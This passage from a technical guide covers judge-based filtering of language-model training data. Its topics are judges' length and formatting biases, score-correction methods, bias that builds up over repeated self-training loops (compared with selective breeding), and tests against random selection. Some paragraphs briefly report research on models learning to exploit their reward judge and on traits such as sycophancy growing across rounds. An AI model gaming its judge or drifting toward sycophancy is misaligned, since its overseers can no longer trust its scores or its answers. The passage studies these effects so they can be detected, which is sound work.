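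Dividing a score by length is a cruder method. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selected pairs of preferred and rejected responses by the difference between their rewards. Dividing by length did not improve the selected data, possibly because it favoured short responses that a model could learn little from. Length did carry some useful information in that collection, since taking the longest 10% of pairs was better than choosing at random, though clearly worse than using the reward difference.

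Developers who train their own reward model can correct for unwanted traits in that model. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) balanced the training comparisons by length and added a length term to the training formula, so that the model's scores would reflect quality. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained on rewritten pairs with the same aim.

Length bands need no fitted curve. Developers sort the pool by length, divide it into bands and keep the highest-scoring 20% of each. With five equal bands and no link between quality and length, the invented filter would gain 0.98, nearly as much as with the index, and length would rise by only 0.07. Bands also work when the judge prefers medium-length answers, a preference that a straight line can't correct. As with the restricted index, the drawback is that the filter will still keep a fifth of very short answers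 even if most of them are bad.

### Change the judge's instructions

In *Judging the Judges* (April 2026), Soumik compared remedies that change how developers prompt a judge. Five judges chose between two answers at a time, and Soumik measured how often they agreed with people on 400 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. One remedy asked the judge to score five criteria, and another asked it to reason step by step. A combined remedy asked for both, ran the judge twice with the answers in opposite orders, and declared a tie if the verdicts differed.

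The last two columns below show the judge's preference for longer answers, measured as the share of pairs where it chose the longer answer minus the share where it chose the shorter one. Soumik used 50 pairs in which the longer answer expanded on the shorter one without adding facts.

| Judge | Agreement, plain prompt | Agreement, criteria | Agreement, reasoning | Agreement, combined | Length preference, plain | Length preference, combined |
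|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% | +0.24 | +0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% | −0.12 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% | −0.04 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% | +0.44 | +0.56 |

The combined remedy clearly improved agreement with people for Claude and Gemini Flash, and probably for Llama. It also increased the preference for longer answers in four of the five judges. With 50 pairs, each of these preferences has a standard error of up to 0.14, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single change. A team that chose its prompt only by how well the judge agreed with people could still end up with longer answers in its training data.

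The judges' preference for formatting was stronger. When two responses had the same content, every judge except GPT-4o strongly favoured the one with headings and lists, by 0.40 to 0.76 on the same kind of scale. Reasoning reduced the preference from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro, but the combined remedy left both above 0.7. Two people preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, compared with 73–97% for the four judges, but they agreed with each other on only about half of the pairs.

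On LLMBar, a test in which the worse answer is superficially appealing, reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87%. The combined remedy lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5% because it turned many correct verdicts into ties. Reversing the order requires a pair of responses, so a filter that scores responses one at a time can use only the criteria and the reasoning. The tests date from 2025, and newer judges may respond differently.

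Soumik recommends putting all answers into the same format before judging. In a filter, the judge would score a plain-text copy of each answer, and the developers would train on the original. The judge then can't reward headings directly, but it also can't tell when a table would have helped the reader.

### Combine several scores

Scores on several criteria form an index only when they are combined. Soumik's judges gave a verdict alongside the five scores, but did not have to base it on their sum. Developers who record the separate scores can calculate the index's weights from careful labels and check which scores rise with length. The benefit will be small if the five scores nearly always rise and fall together.

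An index can also combine scores from several judges. Claude's slight preference for short answers would offset part of Llama's preference for long ones. But four of the five judges favoured formatting, so a panel of them would too. Errors that judges share also limit how much any panel can improve on a single judge.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CROWDSELECT*, combined several models with several dimensions. They used 100,000 instructions, each with answers from 19 models and scores from three reward models, and calculated three measures for every instruction:

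- difficulty, the average score of the answers with its sign reversed
- separability, the variance of the scores
- stability, how well the scores within each family of models follow the models' sizes

They put the measures on a common scale, added them with weights of 1, 1 and 2, and selected equally from ten clusters of similar instructions. They then fine-tuned four small models on these instructions and the best answers to them. The instruction-following version of Llama 3.2 3B scored 7.10 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.36 when fine-tuned on a random selection and 6.65 when fine-tuned on a selection made with the best single measure.

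The combination did not consistently beat single measures, coming first in five of eight comparisons across four models and two benchmarks. For the instruction-following Qwen model, it scored 7.13 on MT-Bench, about the same as before fine-tuning, while stability alone scored 7.29. The difficulty measure also favours instructions with low average scores, which a pool-wide cut would tend to discard. The study supports selecting on several dimensions for better results, but Li and colleagues did not measure length or style, so it provides no evidence about side effects.

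### Correct scores with an error matrix

The corrections so far need either a measured trait or careful labels. In *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024) tried to do without either. Their method, DS2, starts with a judge's scores from 0 to 5 and estimates a six-by-six error matrix. Each entry is the probability that the judge gives score j to an example whose true score is i.

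To estimate the matrix without true scores, Pang and colleagues assume that an example and its two nearest neighbours (those with the most similar text) have the same true score. Any disagreement among the three must then be the judge's error. They use the frequency of each combination of scores to set up equations, which they solve for the matrix and the share of examples with each true score. From these, DS2 calculates how many examples at each score are probably scored wrongly. It picks those whose scores agree least with their neighbours' and replaces their scores with ones based on the neighbours. Since most scores were near 3, this would have lowered the scores of many good examples, so Pang and colleagues limited how readily the method changes a score.

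They scored a pool of 300,000 examples with three judges, selected 10,000 for high scores and unusual content, and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Judge | Average on five benchmarks, original scores | Average, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.2 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.2 | 61.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.7 | 61.1 |

A random 10,000 examples gave 57.4 and the full pool gave 57.7, so most of the improvement was there before the correction. Individual scores also changed substantially in both directions, which the averages don't show. When Pang and colleagues applied the correction to the *AlpaGasus* method, the average rose from 58.1 to 59.5, but the mathematics score fell from 66.0 to 61.5.

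DS2 is better suited to correcting noise than stable bias. If a judge overrates a certain style and an example's two neighbours share that style, all three get the same inflated score and the method detects no error. DS2 also uses one error matrix for the whole pool, so it cannot account for errors that depend on length. And two nearly identical answers can differ in a single number that makes one of them wrong. Pang and colleagues acknowledge this last problem and argue that it matters less because their judges also scored rarity and informativeness, but that does little to help a developer who mainly cares about correctness.

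### Keep more of the pool

A looser cut weakens selection for every trait, including quality. In the invented pool, keeping the top half instead of the top fifth reduces the rise in length from 0.63 to 0.36, but it also reduces the gain in quality from 0.89 to 0.50. Correcting the score is better if developers know what to correct. A looser cut is more useful when the highest scores are suspect, as in the pool with the flawed reward model.

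The results in *CROWDSELECT* suggest that a looser choice of answers may cost little. For instructions with high values on the measures, Li and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the best of the 19 answers, on a random one of the top five, or on a random one of all 19:

| Instructions selected for | Best answer | One of the top five | Any answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 4.74 | 4.87 | 4.69 |
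| Separability | 5.06 | 5.01 | 4.79 |
| Stability | 5.09 | 4.96 | 4.58 |
| All three | 5.13 | 5.05 | 4.61 |

Choosing from the top five kept most of the benefit in MT-Bench scores, although its selection intensity is only about two thirds that of taking the best if scores are normally distributed.

Developers can also repair low-scoring examples. In *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 123,786 examples that still scored low after the DS2 correction and had GPT-4o-mini combine them into 54,888 new ones, with checks and repairs. Three models trained on the new examples did better on average than the same models trained on the full pool of about 300,000. Some of that improvement may come from GPT-4o-mini's writing rather than the discarded material, and a manual check found some new answers unfaithful to their sources.

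### Traits that nobody measured

An index can correct only for measured traits. Suppose the invented judge rewards padding, which correlates with length at 0.7. Holding length constant would reduce the rise in padding only from 0.63 to 0.34, even though a check of length would show no change.

Correcting for one trait can increase another. Suppose the judge rewards both length and jargon, and answers with more jargon tend to be shorter, with a correlation of −0.5. If the preference for jargon is half as strong as the one for length, the original filter raises length by 0.54 and leaves jargon unchanged, because selecting longer answers offsets the preference for jargon. Once the developers hold length constant, jargon rises by 0.29. *Reward Bias Substitution* takes its title from this kind of shift. Comparing the averages before the correction would not have revealed the preference for jargon,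 and a regression would have revealed it only if the developers had counted jargon.

Many traits are easy to count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length, line breaks, exclamation marks, bold text, and the share of words that a response repeats from the question. Developers can leave a few such traits out of the index and use them to check for new shifts after the correction. They should also read some of the examples that entered the training set only because of the correction, since a person may notice a habit that isn't on any list.

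## Watch what repeated rounds of filtering do

Correcting a filter once may not be enough if developers run it repeatedly. In each round, the newly trained model writes the next pool of responses, the judge filters it, and developers train again on the responses that pass. Because each round builds on what the judge selected in the one before, a small preference of the judge's can grow, and the pool becomes less varied.

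### Selection uses up variance

Breeders call the fall in variance that selection causes the Bulmer effect, after Michael Bulmer, who described it in 1971. Selected parents are more alike than the herd they came from, so their offspring vary less too. In the standard model, with very many genes of very small effect, the change depends only on how intense and how accurate the selection is, as Hill (2010) explains in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*. The formula is the one that gave the narrowing of length in a filtered dataset:

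variance among the kept = (1 − k · r²) × variance in the pool, with k = i(i − x).

In the invented pool, the squared correlation between quality and the score, r², is 0.40 and k is 0.78, so the kept examples have 69% of the pool's variance in quality.

Filtering also creates a correlation between quality and stable bias, which were independent before. Unlike an excellent answer, a mediocre one can't pass the cut without help from bias or luck, so the correlation is negative, at −0.29 among the kept examples. When the judge scores similar answers again, quality and bias partly cancel out, which makes good answers harder to identify.

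Suppose the new model reproduces the mix of kept answers exactly, scores in the new pool are again normally distributed, and the developers use the same judge to keep the top 20% in every round. The gains below are in standard deviations of the original score.

| Round | Variance of quality in the pool | Correlation of score with quality | Gain in quality | Gain in stable bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
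| 1 | 100% | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 69% | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 56% | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

By the fourth round, the correlation between the judge's scores and answer quality has halved. The judge hasn't changed, but the answers now differ less in quality, while the noise in the scores is as large as before. A developer who used the first round's correlation to forecast the fourth round's gain would greatly overestimate it.

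Breeders lose accuracy in the same way. In an example from *Response to genomic selection* (Van Grevenhof, Van Arendonk and Bijma, 2012), breeders predict breeding values from genetic markers and keep 5% of the animals. The correlation between predicted and true breeding values falls from 0.80 before selection to 0.70 after a few generations.

The loss is greater when breeders select repeatedly on the same information. Gorjanc, Bijma and Hickey (2015), in *Reliability of pedigree-based and genomic evaluations in selected populations*, simulated a herd in which young females had no records of their own. Based on the variance in the founding population, the squared correlation between their estimated and true breeding values should have been 35%, but it was 13%. For estimates from pedigree alone, it was 3% instead of 27%. The breeders had already used most of that information to choose the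 parents, so it was of little use for distinguishing among the offspring.

### Herds recover variance that a model may not

Offspring inherit a different half of each parent's genes, which restores some of the variance in every generation. Van Grevenhof and colleagues' model gives the variance in the next generation as

V′ = ½(1 − k · r²)V + ½V₀,

where V is the current variance and V₀ the variance before any selection. If quality were an inherited trait, and bias and noise were not, its variance would recover from 69% to 84% in the next generation and eventually settle at about 79%. Real losses can be smaller still. *Emerging issues in genomic selection* reports a loss of about 13% among the females of a French dairy sheep breed, from 1.8 million milk records.

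Selection can still reach a limit, where a trait stops changing even though breeders keep selecting for it. They may have used up the useful genetic variation, or the trait may have reached a physical boundary. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* describes an Illinois experiment that has selected maize for high or low oil content for over 100 generations. The low-oil lines stopped at almost 0% oil, but oil content in the high-oil lines kept rising. Many genes affect oil content, and mutation may have added new variation.

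The invented loop would approach a different kind of limit, where all the answers get about the same score. After many rounds, a third of the original variance in quality would remain, but the better answers would have correspondingly less of whatever the judge overrates, so filtering by score couldn't select them. If the judge marks out of ten, the loop can reach a limit even sooner, once most answers tie at the top mark.

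A model can combine the structure of one training answer with the content of another, and it can produce answers that resemble none of the kept examples. Unlike genetic recombination, this doesn't restore a fixed amount of variance. How often it happens depends on the sampling temperature, the prompts and how much training has narrowed the model's output. Developers who reuse the same prompts at a low temperature may get little new material. New prompts help most when they require different kinds of answers, rather than rewording requests for the same ones.

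Breeders can also bring in variation from elsewhere. Bult and Lynch (2000) crossed two lines of mice that had stopped responding to selection for large nests, and further selection then increased nest size again. Using several models to write the pool may have a similar effect. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) divided a fixed amount of data among 1 to 16 models and retrained them on their combined output. A single model predicted text best at the start. Averaged over ten rounds, four models did best, and the best number of models rose as the rounds continued. This experiment had no judge, so it supports using several models but doesn't show how many a filtered loop needs.

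Human writing is another source. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) ran loops of 20 generations with small language models and no judge filter. Each generation added 4,000 texts to a growing pool, some from the latest model and the rest from people. On one collection of tweets, quality and variety hardly changed when the model wrote a sixteenth of the new texts. The losses grew as the model's share rose to about half, then levelled off. Two other collections showed only small losses, so the safe share of machine-written text depends on the data.

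### Noise fades while the judge's bias accumulates

In the first round, noise accounts for 0.56 of the rise in the kept examples' scores. None of that noise carries over to the next round, because a lucky score isn't a feature of the text, so the model can't learn it. The next pool gets fresh noise, which favours different answers. Even when the judge runs at a temperature of zero, its quirks mostly affect different answers each round, unless they depend on something the model can imitate.

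Stable bias does depend on such features, and an unchanged judge rewards them every round. After four rounds, the loop in the invented example has raised quality by 1.35 and bias by 0.68. On the original ten-point scale, the judge's average score for the next pool would be 9.0, up from 6.0, but a careful check would put it at 8.0. Using a different judge with different wording each round would help somewhat, because only the half of the bias that all the judges share would then favor the same traits every time.

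Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens if such a loop continues. In their model, a person sees K candidates and picks one with a probability proportional to exp(r), where r is its reward. The next model learns the distribution of picked answers perfectly. They prove that

new average of exp(r) ≥ old average + (K − 1)/K × variance of exp(r)/highest exp(r).

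The average reward rises more in each round when the rewards vary more, as in selective breeding. But the variance of the rewards shrinks toward zero, and eventually the model produces only the highest-reward answers that the original model could produce. With very many candidates, each round multiplies an answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r), where r is its reward. If one answer's reward is one point higher than another's, the ratio of their probabilities grows by a factor of 2.7 in one round and 148 in five. Answers that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions, so the loop preserves variety that doesn't affect the reward.

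*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a judge that accepts data close to its own belief and rejects the rest. The setting is linear regression, where the truth and the judge's belief are both lists of numbers. Filtering can improve the first estimates by removing random errors, but with enough data in later rounds, the estimate converges on the judge's belief. A stricter judge speeds up convergence without changing the final estimate. The estimate therefore converges on the truth if the judge is unbiased, but if the judge is slightly biased, early gains can later stall or reverse.

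These results differ because Yi and colleagues' judge pulls the data toward a fixed point, while a cut that keeps the top scores always favours more of whatever the judge rewards. If a judge simply prefers longer answers, the cut doesn't stop them from growing past a sensible length. They stop growing when the model can't produce longer ones, when the scores reach their ceiling, or when length starts to lower the score in other ways.

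### Experiments with curated output

Ferbach and colleagues tested their theory on a model that generates small pictures in ten classes, such as planes and frogs. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 50,000 images, and they kept 2,500 by comparing candidates. The reward was an image classifier's confidence, whichever class it predicted. The mix of classes became increasingly uneven because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When real images made up two thirds of the training data, the mix stayed about even, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

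They also prove that the model stays within a fixed distance of the reference data if curated examples make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of candidates each example is chosen from. With four candidates, less than a quarter of the data could be curated. Their experiment suggests that this limit is stricter than necessary. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) proposes another remedy, selecting by several preferences instead of a single reward.

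Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested repeated training without any selection in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave language models one of seven traits, including sycophancy and superstitious optimism, and repeatedly fine-tuned them on their own output, restarting from the original model each round. The traits mostly stayed the same or faded. Of 270 trials that used documents instead of conversations, only 12 showed clear growth, defined as a rise of at least 15 points out of 100 from the fourth round on. Growth could also depend on a small difference in the number of starting examples. With 24, one model became more superstitious each round until its answers were mostly lucky emojis, but with 26 the trait disappeared.

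The results changed when they trained models to prefer the latest model's answers to the original model's. Traits then often grew from round to round, as long as training continued from the latest model. Restarting from the original model mostly prevented this. None of these experiments filtered by a judge's score, so they don't show what many rounds of reward-model selection would do. Such selection seemed to raise sycophancy slightly in Africa and Mani's models. The preference-training experiments do suggest that if an unwanted trait grows steadily over repeated rounds, a consistent preference is a more likely cause than retraining alone.

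Restarting from the original model doesn't stop changes that pass through the data. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, also restarted this way in each of ten generations. Two models with 7 billion parameters wrote 50,000 passages per generation. The researchers trained on all the passages, a random 70%, or the 70% that a larger model scored highest. The scores measured how well a reader could answer questions about the passages, whether the passages contradicted themselves, and how well they survived summarising. Keeping the top 70% is mild selection, with an intensity of about 0.5 if scores are normally distributed.

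One measure was how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. For the Llama model, it started at 0.41 and ended at 0.31 without a filter, 0.33 with the random filter and 0.48 with the quality filter. The random filter barely helped, so the benefit came from the scores and not from training on less text. But irregular verb forms still declined with the quality filter, by 15.3% instead of 42.7%. A passage with a regularised verb can still be clear and consistent, so the verb probably did little to lower its score.

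How much variety survives depends on what the filter scores. Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on its own output for six generations, keeping 40 of 80 documents each time. In one loop the documents were picked at random. In another they were the ones where the model had been most uncertain about the next word, and in a third they were the least repetitive ones, as measured by a program from the text alone.

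| Change compared with random choice, generation 6 | Model's uncertainty | Least repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Different three-word sequences | +7% | +42% |
| Vocabulary | +4% | +30% |
| Repeated four-word sequences | −3% | −19% |

The differences for the uncertainty filter could be due to chance. The repetition filter did better partly because it selected for nearly the same thing the outcomes measured. Mitchell did not test whether the documents were accurate or useful. There was only one loop of each kind, so the statistics don't show how much a second loop would differ.

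Another of Mitchell's experiments shows how a score can stop being useful within a round. A model rephrased texts repeatedly, and the uncertainty and repetition measures fell together from one generation to the next. But within a generation, the texts had become too similar for the two measures to keep ranking them in the same order. A developer who looked only at averages would have thought the measures still agreed.

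### Bring in information from outside the loop

A judge can prevent decline if it has information the model lacks. Yi and colleagues trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits. Their judge was a classifier trained on up to 60,000 real images to tell real digits from generated ones. In each of 40 rounds, the model generated new digits, the judge selected the most realistic 10% of each digit, and the researchers retrained the model on those.Selecting 10% of each digit kept the easy digits from displacing the harder ones.

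The evaluation compared the statistics of generated and real images, with lower values meaning a closer match. The best filtered loop reached 21.17, against 17.56 for a model trained directly on all 60,000 real images. Loops without a filter got much worse, and judges trained on fewer real images led to an early plateau or a decline. Filtering passed on much of what the best judge had learned from the real images, but training on them directly worked better. A developer who has enough good data to train such a judge should therefore consider training the model on that data too.

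The same researchers had a small language model summarise news articles for 15 rounds. A program scored each summary by its word overlap with a human-written one, and they kept the top 12.5%. Scores on new articles rose for several rounds and then held steady, whereas without the filter they stayed near their starting level. The human summaries gave the filter reliable outside information in each round. But the test used the same measure as the filter, so it couldn't have detected summaries that matched more words without being better.

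When no such reference exists, developers can retrain the judge on fresh labels. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds of reinforcement learning, which exploits a judge's errors more directly than filtering does. In each round, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, used in place of human labellers, labelled new answers to 1,000 instructions. A much smaller reward model trained on those labels then became the judge.

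The gap between the small judge's scores and the large model's narrowed from round to round. Keeping labels from every round worked better than using only the latest ones. Gains became small after three rounds, and none of the methods the researchers tried closed the gap completely. Averaging the judges from different rounds was no better than using the newest one, except with larger reward models. Because the large model supplied both the labels and the final measure, the experiment can't show what happens when human labelers share a bias.

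### What to track in each round

As with a single filter, the measurements require a random sample of the unfiltered pool, but repeated filtering requires a new sample each round. Measuring only the kept examples would mix the effects of the latest filter with changes in the model.

Teams can record the average and variance of each main trait in every round and compare them with the first round and the previous one. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation per round may look harmless, but after ten rounds it adds up to a whole standard deviation. If the variance falls quickly, new prompts, a looser score cutoff or a second model may restore some of it. A higher temperature also increases variance, but some of the increase may just be mistakes.

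Measuring the correlation between score and quality in each round requires careful labels on examples from the new pool. With 200 labels per round, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.05, just small enough to detect a fall from 0.63 to 0.48. The labeled examples should be new each round, because a loop that reuses its test items can adapt to them, as Hu and Tang's instruction-writing loops did.

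A fall in this correlation can mean that the pool has become more uniform or that the judge makes larger errors on the new answers. To tell these apart, developers can put scores and labels on the same scale and measure the variance of their difference. In the invented loop, this variance falls slightly, from 0.60 to 0.57, so the lower correlation comes from the narrower pool. If the variance grows, the model has started to write answers that the judge can't assess well, and a new judge would help more than a more varied pool.

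The gap between the judge's average score and an outside measure, such as the careful labels from the same round, shows how much bias has built up. In the invented loop, the gap is 0.4 points after one round and 1.0 after four. Checking 200 answers would estimate the gap with a standard error of about 0.08 points. Human raters need clear criteria that stay the same between rounds, since their tastes may change as they read more of the model's output. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies loops in which this happens.

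If the judge's scores keep rising while the outside measure stays flat or falls, the developers should stop and return to an earlier model. Wolf and colleagues found that once a model had learned to exploit its judge, later rounds with better judges didn't undo the damage when each round continued training from the latest model. Developers who save the model and its training data from every round can restart from the last one that did well on the outside measure.

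## Test the filter against simple alternatives

A model trained on filtered data may improve for reasons unrelated to the judge. Fine-tuning on any part of the pool may help, and so may training on longer answers. To find out whether the judge selected for quality, developers can use simpler methods to choose other training sets from the same pool, train the same model on each, and compare the results.

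### Five training sets

Suppose the filter keeps 20,000 examples. The developers fine-tune the same starting model on each of these sets:

- the 20,000 examples that the judge scored highest
- 20,000 examples drawn at random
- a random set with as many tokens as the judge's set
- the 20,000 longest responses
- the 20,000 examples that the judge scored highest within length bands

The first random set shows what fine-tuning does without selection. The second, which matches the filtered set's token count, is needed because a judge that scores long answers higher also selects more text for the model to learn from. In *DeGMatch* (2026), which compares ways of selecting reasoning data, general-purpose selection methods produced sets of 10,000 mathematics examples with anywhere from 34.9 million to 142.3 million tokens, while a random set had 60.3 million. Developers can match the token count by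 drawing random examples until they reach the same total.

The longest responses show whether a program that counts words would have done as well as the judge. The length bands show whether the scores still help when length hardly varies. Developers who could train on the whole pool should add it as a sixth set, because a filtered set can beat a random sample and still do worse than the whole pool.

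The filter and its alternatives should differ only in which examples they select. In *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay* (2026), every method used the same pool, number of examples, shuffling order, random seed, training schedule and number of passes through the data. With one pass, a larger set also means more training steps, so if the token-matched set does better than the ordinary random set, the extra steps may be the reason.

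Each set needs several training runs, and each random run needs a newly drawn sample. One run on the filtered data proves little, because it would beat all of five random runs by chance one time in six. Three filtered runs would all beat five random runs by chance only one time in 56.

The invented pool shows what such a test might find. The example again assumes that transmission is 0.3 for correctness and 0.9 for length, that length accounts for all of the judge's stable bias, and that length is unrelated to quality. The table compares each model with the one trained on a random set. The first two columns are in standard deviations and the last is in points out of ten.

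| Training set | Rise in correctness | Rise in length | Rise in the filtering judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest responses | 0 | 1.26 | 0.85 |
| Highest scores | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Highest scores within length bands | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.32 |

The filtering judge ranks the three models in reverse order of correctness. It scores the model trained on the longest responses highest, though that model is no more correct than the random one. A 500-prompt test of correctness would show that both judge-filtered models beat the random one, since 0.27 is about four standard errors. The test could not distinguish 0.27 from 0.29, but the difference in response length between those two models would be obvious.

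### The thousand longest answers

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested selection by length in *Long Is More for Alignment*, using Alpaca, the dataset that *AlpaGasus* had filtered with a judge. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. They compared it with models trained on all of Alpaca, on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that GPT-3.5 scored highest, and on LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that people had picked from online forums or written themselves. GPT-4 and PaLM-2 then judged the models' answers to 1,030 new instructions. The table shows how often the model trained on the longest responses won and lost; the remaining comparisons were ties.

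| Opponent's training data | Won, GPT-4 | Lost, GPT-4 | Won, PaLM-2 | Lost, PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 highest scores | 67.7% | 15.8% | 71.9% | 7.3% |
| All of Alpaca | 72.4% | 15.2% | 78.1% | 6.7% |
| LIMA | 46.3% | 28.3% | 47.0% | 26.1% |

GPT-3.5 had given most of the longest responses a score of 3.5, so the *AlpaGasus* cut at 4.5 would have discarded them.

The models also differed in how much they wrote:

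| Training data | Average tokens in training responses | Average tokens in the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 51 | 86 |
| 1,000 highest scores | 64 | 100 |
| 1,000 longest responses | 257 | 225 |
| LIMA | 531 | 212 |

The responses the judge chose were about a quarter longer than the pool's average. With the model trained on all of Alpaca as a rough baseline, the transmission of length was 0.68 for the longest responses and 1.1 for the highest-scoring ones. LIMA's responses were twice as long as the longest Alpaca responses, but the models trained on these two sets wrote answers of similar length.

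The longest responses' large advantage over the judge's choices did not appear on benchmarks with fixed answers. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on the longest responses averaged 54.1 and the one trained on the highest-scoring examples averaged 54.4. The model trained on LIMA averaged 55.9, the one trained on all of Alpaca 53.3, and the model before fine-tuning 53.1. These multiple-choice tests don't measure how well a model explains anything, but the scores give no evidence that training on the longest responses made the model right more often than training on the judge's choices did.

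Choosing the longest responses also worked less well outside the main comparison. On Evol-Instruct, which Zhao and colleagues consider better than Alpaca, the model trained on the longest responses won 33–42% of comparisons with the model trained on the judge's choices and lost 35–38%, depending on the test set. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark scored by a judge, the model trained on the judge's choices did slightly better (4.32% against 4.09%) despite shorter answers. With a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, training on LIMA beat training on the longest responses by 44.3% to 36.2%.

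### Useful information or a taste for length

Zhao and colleagues argue that long responses make better training data because they contain more information and are harder to memorise. This is plausible for Alpaca, where the typical response was only a sentence or two. In the 425 human comparisons they collected, people preferred the model trained on the longest responses to the one trained on all of Alpaca 71.0% of the time, although the researchers had told them to ignore length. It is unclear how well people can follow that instruction, and the comparisons did not include the judge's choices.

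The other explanation is that GPT-4 and PaLM-2 simply rate longer answers higher. Zhao and colleagues tested this by making the answers more similar in length, first by preventing the competing Llama models from ending an answer before 150 tokens. The model trained on the longest responses still beat the one trained on the judge's choices by 57.0% to 23.0%, but forcing a model to continue past where it would have stopped probably makes its answers worse.

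Their second method was more natural. They asked one Mistral model to write more paragraphs and the other to use as few words as possible:

| Mistral models | Average tokens, longest responses | Average tokens, highest scores | Longest responses won | Longest responses lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 184 | 106 | 67.4% | 14.5% |
| Instructions about length | 158 | 143 | 45.4% | 32.0% |

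The margin fell from 53 points to 13, so most of the advantage seems to have depended on answer length, though the new instructions may have changed the answers in other ways. The remaining 13 points, and the win over LIMA with answers of about the same length, suggest that the model also learned something useful from the longest responses. Zhao and colleagues call their evidence against length bias conclusive, which is too strong. Their main comparisons also lack a random set of 1,000 examples, so they don't show how much of the gain over the full data came from using a small training set.

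### Random choice is hard to beat

*Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2025) added the missing random sets, with three versions of each. It compared four selection methods in more than 60 configurations, using four instruction collections and several training set sizes. Two of the methods were the *AlpaGasus* judge filter and selection by length. The other two were Cherry, which selects examples that are difficult for a briefly trained model, and DEITA, which adds examples that differ from those it has already selected. All the models started from the 7-billion-parameter version of the first LLaMA.

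No method beat random choice consistently across the benchmarks. On length-corrected AlpacaEval, only DEITA beat random choice in every configuration, and its lead shrank as the training set grew from 5,000 to 10,000 examples. On Dolly, a human-written dataset, Cherry was the best of the four methods with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000, so a filter chosen in a small pilot can be the wrong one for a larger training set.

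The filters also ranked differently depending on the benchmark. Random selection did worst on MMLU but was competitive on the average of a broader group of tests. AlpacaEval and IFEval both measure how well a model follows instructions, yet their results were barely related, and with the largest training sets they tended to move in opposite directions. Developers who choose a benchmark after seeing the results could make almost any of these filters look good.

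One result favours selection. Diddee and Ippolito also removed every example that any of the four methods had chosen and trained models on random samples of the rest. These models usually did worse than all the others. This suggests that the methods were finding useful examples, but that an ordinary random sample contained enough of them.

Filtering by a judge's score may not save money. Scoring all of Alpaca with GPT-3.5 cost $12.66, while fine-tuning on all of it cost $15.60. Prices have changed since, but developers still have to include the cost of scoring when they compare a filter with random choice.

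Two other studies reached similar results. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) compared selected sets of 10,000 examples with five random draws and found that no selection method consistently beat them by more than one point. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the researchers kept the 15,607 reasoning examples with the clearest structure and predicted that these would beat a random set by more than two points. The average structure score rose from 0.59 to 0.84, but the model's accuracy was 69.5, compared with 69.0 for the random set and 69.5 for all 62,562 examples.

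### Why random sets do well

A random sample keeps roughly the same mix of topics as the pool. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, tested whether this explains its success. They grouped examples by a model's internal representation of them and compared the share of each group in the pool, P, with its share in the selected set, Q. With M as the average of the two, their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

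½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M),

which is zero when the selected set has the same mix as the pool.

They selected data with five scores of difficulty, such as how little probability a model assigned to the correct answer. On three sets of multiple-choice questions, random choice often matched or beat these scores. Random choice also had the lowest divergence from the pool, and the correlation between divergence and accuracy was between −0.71 and −0.90. But this correlation combines training sets of different sizes. Larger sets usually resemble the pool more and also train better models, so some of the correlation would appear even if the mix of topics didn't matter.

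Choosing one example from each group gives better evidence. Pandia and colleagues tried this on 50,000 examples from Tulu 3, which covers many subjects:

| Selection method | MMLU, 5% of data | HumanEval, 5% of data | HumanEval, 25% of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example per group | 62.6 | 31.8 | 40.2 |
| Random | 61.2 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| Most improbable answers | 61.0 | 30.3 | 31.4 |
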